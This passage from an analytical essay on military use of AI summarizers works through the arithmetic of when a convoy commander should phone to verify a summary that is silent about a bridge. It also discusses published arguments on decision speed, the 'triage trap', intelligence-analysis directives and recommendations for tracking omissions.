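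*CareTransition-Audit* (2026), which tests automated checks of discharge summaries, warns that people can become too confident in an incomplete document when a checker misses a gap, and that they learn to ignore a checker that gives too many false alarms.

### Is a phone call worth the delay?

Suppose the commander has read the summary, sees nothing about the bridge and could phone the engineers before the convoy leaves. On this road the bridge is closed one night in ten, half as often as in the earlier examples. The chain loses a report of a closure with probability 0.271. If the summary is silent, then

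P(closed | silent) = (0.10 × 0.271) / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.271) = 0.0271 / 0.9271 ≈ 2.9%

In every hundred nights, the summary is silent on the 90 when the bridge is open and on roughly three when it is closed but the report gets lost. A silent summary therefore lowers the risk that the bridge is closed from 10 percent to 2.9 percent.

Let a convoy stuck at the bridge cost 100 units of harm, and let the phone call discover a closure 80 percent of the time. The value of calling is

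0.029 × 0.80 × 100 ≈ 2.3 units

The commander should call if the delay would do less than 2.3 units of harm, and otherwise send the trucks. If the call reveals no closure, a risk of about 0.6 percent remains.

This calculation assumes that somebody reports every closure and that the chain never invents one. It also assumes that taking the long road loses nothing and that the engineers never wrongly say the bridge is closed. Calling is worth less with more realistic numbers. If taking the long road loses 10 units and the engineers wrongly report an open bridge as closed 5 percent of the time, calling is worth about 1.6 units.

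The answer depends much more on the harm at stake and on how often the chain loses reports:

| Chance that the chain loses the report | Chance of closure after silence | Value of calling if a blocked convoy costs 100 | Value if it costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 0.4 | 44 |
| 27.1% | 2.9% | 2.3 | 234 |
| 50% | 5.3% | 4.2 | 421 |
| 100% | 10.0% | 8.0 | 800 |

The last column might apply if trucks stuck at the bridge would come under artillery fire. The commander should then accept a fairly harmful delay to make the call, even with a good summarizer.

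High stakes do not always favor checking, because delay can be catastrophic too. Suppose the waiting unit will be overrun if the ammunition comes too late, whether the call delays the convoy or the convoy is blocked. The size of the disaster then cancels out, and the call is worth making only if it raises the chance of arriving too late by less than 0.029 × 0.80, or 2.3 percentage points.

Most headquarters do not know how often their summarizers lose reports. For a single decision, the commander can use an average of the plausible rates. If 4 percent and 50 percent seem equally likely, the commander should use 27 percent, which again makes the call worth about 2.3 units. If the delay does more than 8 units of harm, calling is not worthwhile even when the chain loses every report. But if the delay does 3 units of harm, the commander should call if the loss rate is 50 percent but not if it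 is 4 percent, so measuring the rate would change what the headquarters does every night.

The same numbers show why a field for bridges is valuable. Suppose the engineers report every night whether the bridge is open or closed, and the chain loses 27.1 percent of these reports regardless of what they contain. With the field, the commander sees "not stated" on about 27 nights in a hundred. The risk on those nights is the original 10 percent, so calling is worth 8 units. On the other nights the form gives the bridge's condition, so the commander doesn't need to call.

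Without the field, a commander would have to call on about 93 nights in a hundred to discover the same closures. If each delay does 3 units of harm, calling that often is not worthwhile, and without calls, closures do an average of 271 units of harm over a hundred nights. With the field, delays do about 81 units of harm and missed closures about 54, for a total of 135. The form therefore halves the harm, provided the model fills it in correctly and the engineers report open bridges.

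Sometimes the commander can act and check at the same time. If the short and long roads share their first few kilometres, the trucks can leave while an officer phones the engineers. Checking then adds almost no delay, as long as the answer reaches the drivers by radio before the fork.

### The dispute over speed

Many commanders would be impatient with a rule requiring them to verify everything. Perry (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a US Air Force study of language models, explains that leaders who decide faster than the enemy gain an advantage. Many therefore prefer an 80 percent solution now to a perfect one that arrives too late. Perry adds that a flawed decision is still flawed even if made instantly.

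The case for acting quickly is strong when delay itself causes harm, as it does for heart-attack patients and for a unit without ammunition. Machine summaries may also give commanders time to check, because they are so quick to read.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 treats military AI as a race and ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment. It calls for military users to get the newest models within 30 days of public release. The strategy is mostly about how fast the armed forces adopt AI, and it does not tell a convoy commander to act on a summary without calling to check it. But fast adoption affects that decision too, because a headquarters that changes models every few months has to remeasure its omission rate each time.

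Talbert (2026), an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, warns in *The Triage Trap* that speed can narrow a decision before the commander sees it. In what Talbert calls the triage trap, the software has already removed from view every possible target except the machine's choice. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which the commander sees several possible targets and gives the machine's choice too much weight. The missing bridge fits the triage trap well, since the commander never gets the fact that would make the long road look better.

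Talbert's own evidence is thin. In a training exercise, an AI system monitoring hotel cameras gave low priority to the feed that showed a disguised man leaving by a side exit. An analyst later found him by rewinding the recording. Talbert offers this as an illustration rather than proof, and the exercise does not show how often such systems give low priority to something important.

Talbert proposes three safeguards for decisions to use force. The person who authorizes a strike should not be the one who found the target, analysts should make an initial judgment before they see the software's confidence score, and the decision-maker should give a one-sentence reason. He acknowledges that these take staff and time, and that people under pressure may treat them as formalities. They would also do little for the convoy, where a decision-maker could still give "Shortest road, dry, no enemy contact"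 as the reason for choosing a route with a closed bridge.

His other proposal, which is more useful here, is that doctrine should specify when software must show alternatives, competing explanations or uncertainty instead of one recommendation. For the convoy, the summary could describe both roads under the same headings, so that a "not stated" for one bridge stands out.

Talbert agrees that missile defense may leave no time for such safeguards, and Perry agrees that fast advice has to be reliable. They differ mainly over where to put the burden. Perry focuses on whether a model deserves trust, while Talbert focuses on whether the institution protects people who stop to question the model. Talbert's approach seems clearly right for an irreversible strike with hours to spare. For the convoy, a prepared form and phone number would be less burdensome than a general duty to slow down.

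Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress urges lawmakers to add safeguards to the defense bill for fiscal year 2027.

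### What the rules require

US intelligence agencies have had rules on sourcing and uncertainty since before language models came into use. Directive 203, issued in 2015, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and judgments, and consider alternative explanations. A companion directive, 206, requires analytic products to cite their sources.

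These standards apply to the finished product, so an assessment that a chatbot drafted should also have to meet them. The report on the Chinese ship should therefore have disclosed that its central claim was a chatbot's inference. Citations do not reveal omissions. Directive 203 comes closer to covering them because, under it, analysts should explain how gaps in their knowledge affect a judgment, but they can explain only the gaps they know about. An overnight summary for a convoy would probably not count as an analytic product.

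Talbert similarly complains that military policy requires a person in the decision but often leaves unclear what that person must do. A rule that somebody must "review" a summary has the same weakness. In the Pennsylvania trial, doctors must review and edit each AI draft as necessary, which leaves them to decide how much of the chart to reread. Australia's national safety standards give hospitals a more specific duty, emphasizing structured handovers with a chance for questions and confirmation.

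CSET recommends that commanders decide in advance where and when their staffs may use decision-support software, train and qualify the operators, and recertify units regularly. It also recommends that each unit have an officer who records the software's flaws and users' mistakes. For summaries, that record should include every important fact later found missing. The record would undercount omissions, because some would go unnoticed, but headquarters could calculate a minimum loss rate from it and use that rate when deciding whether a phone call is worth the delay.
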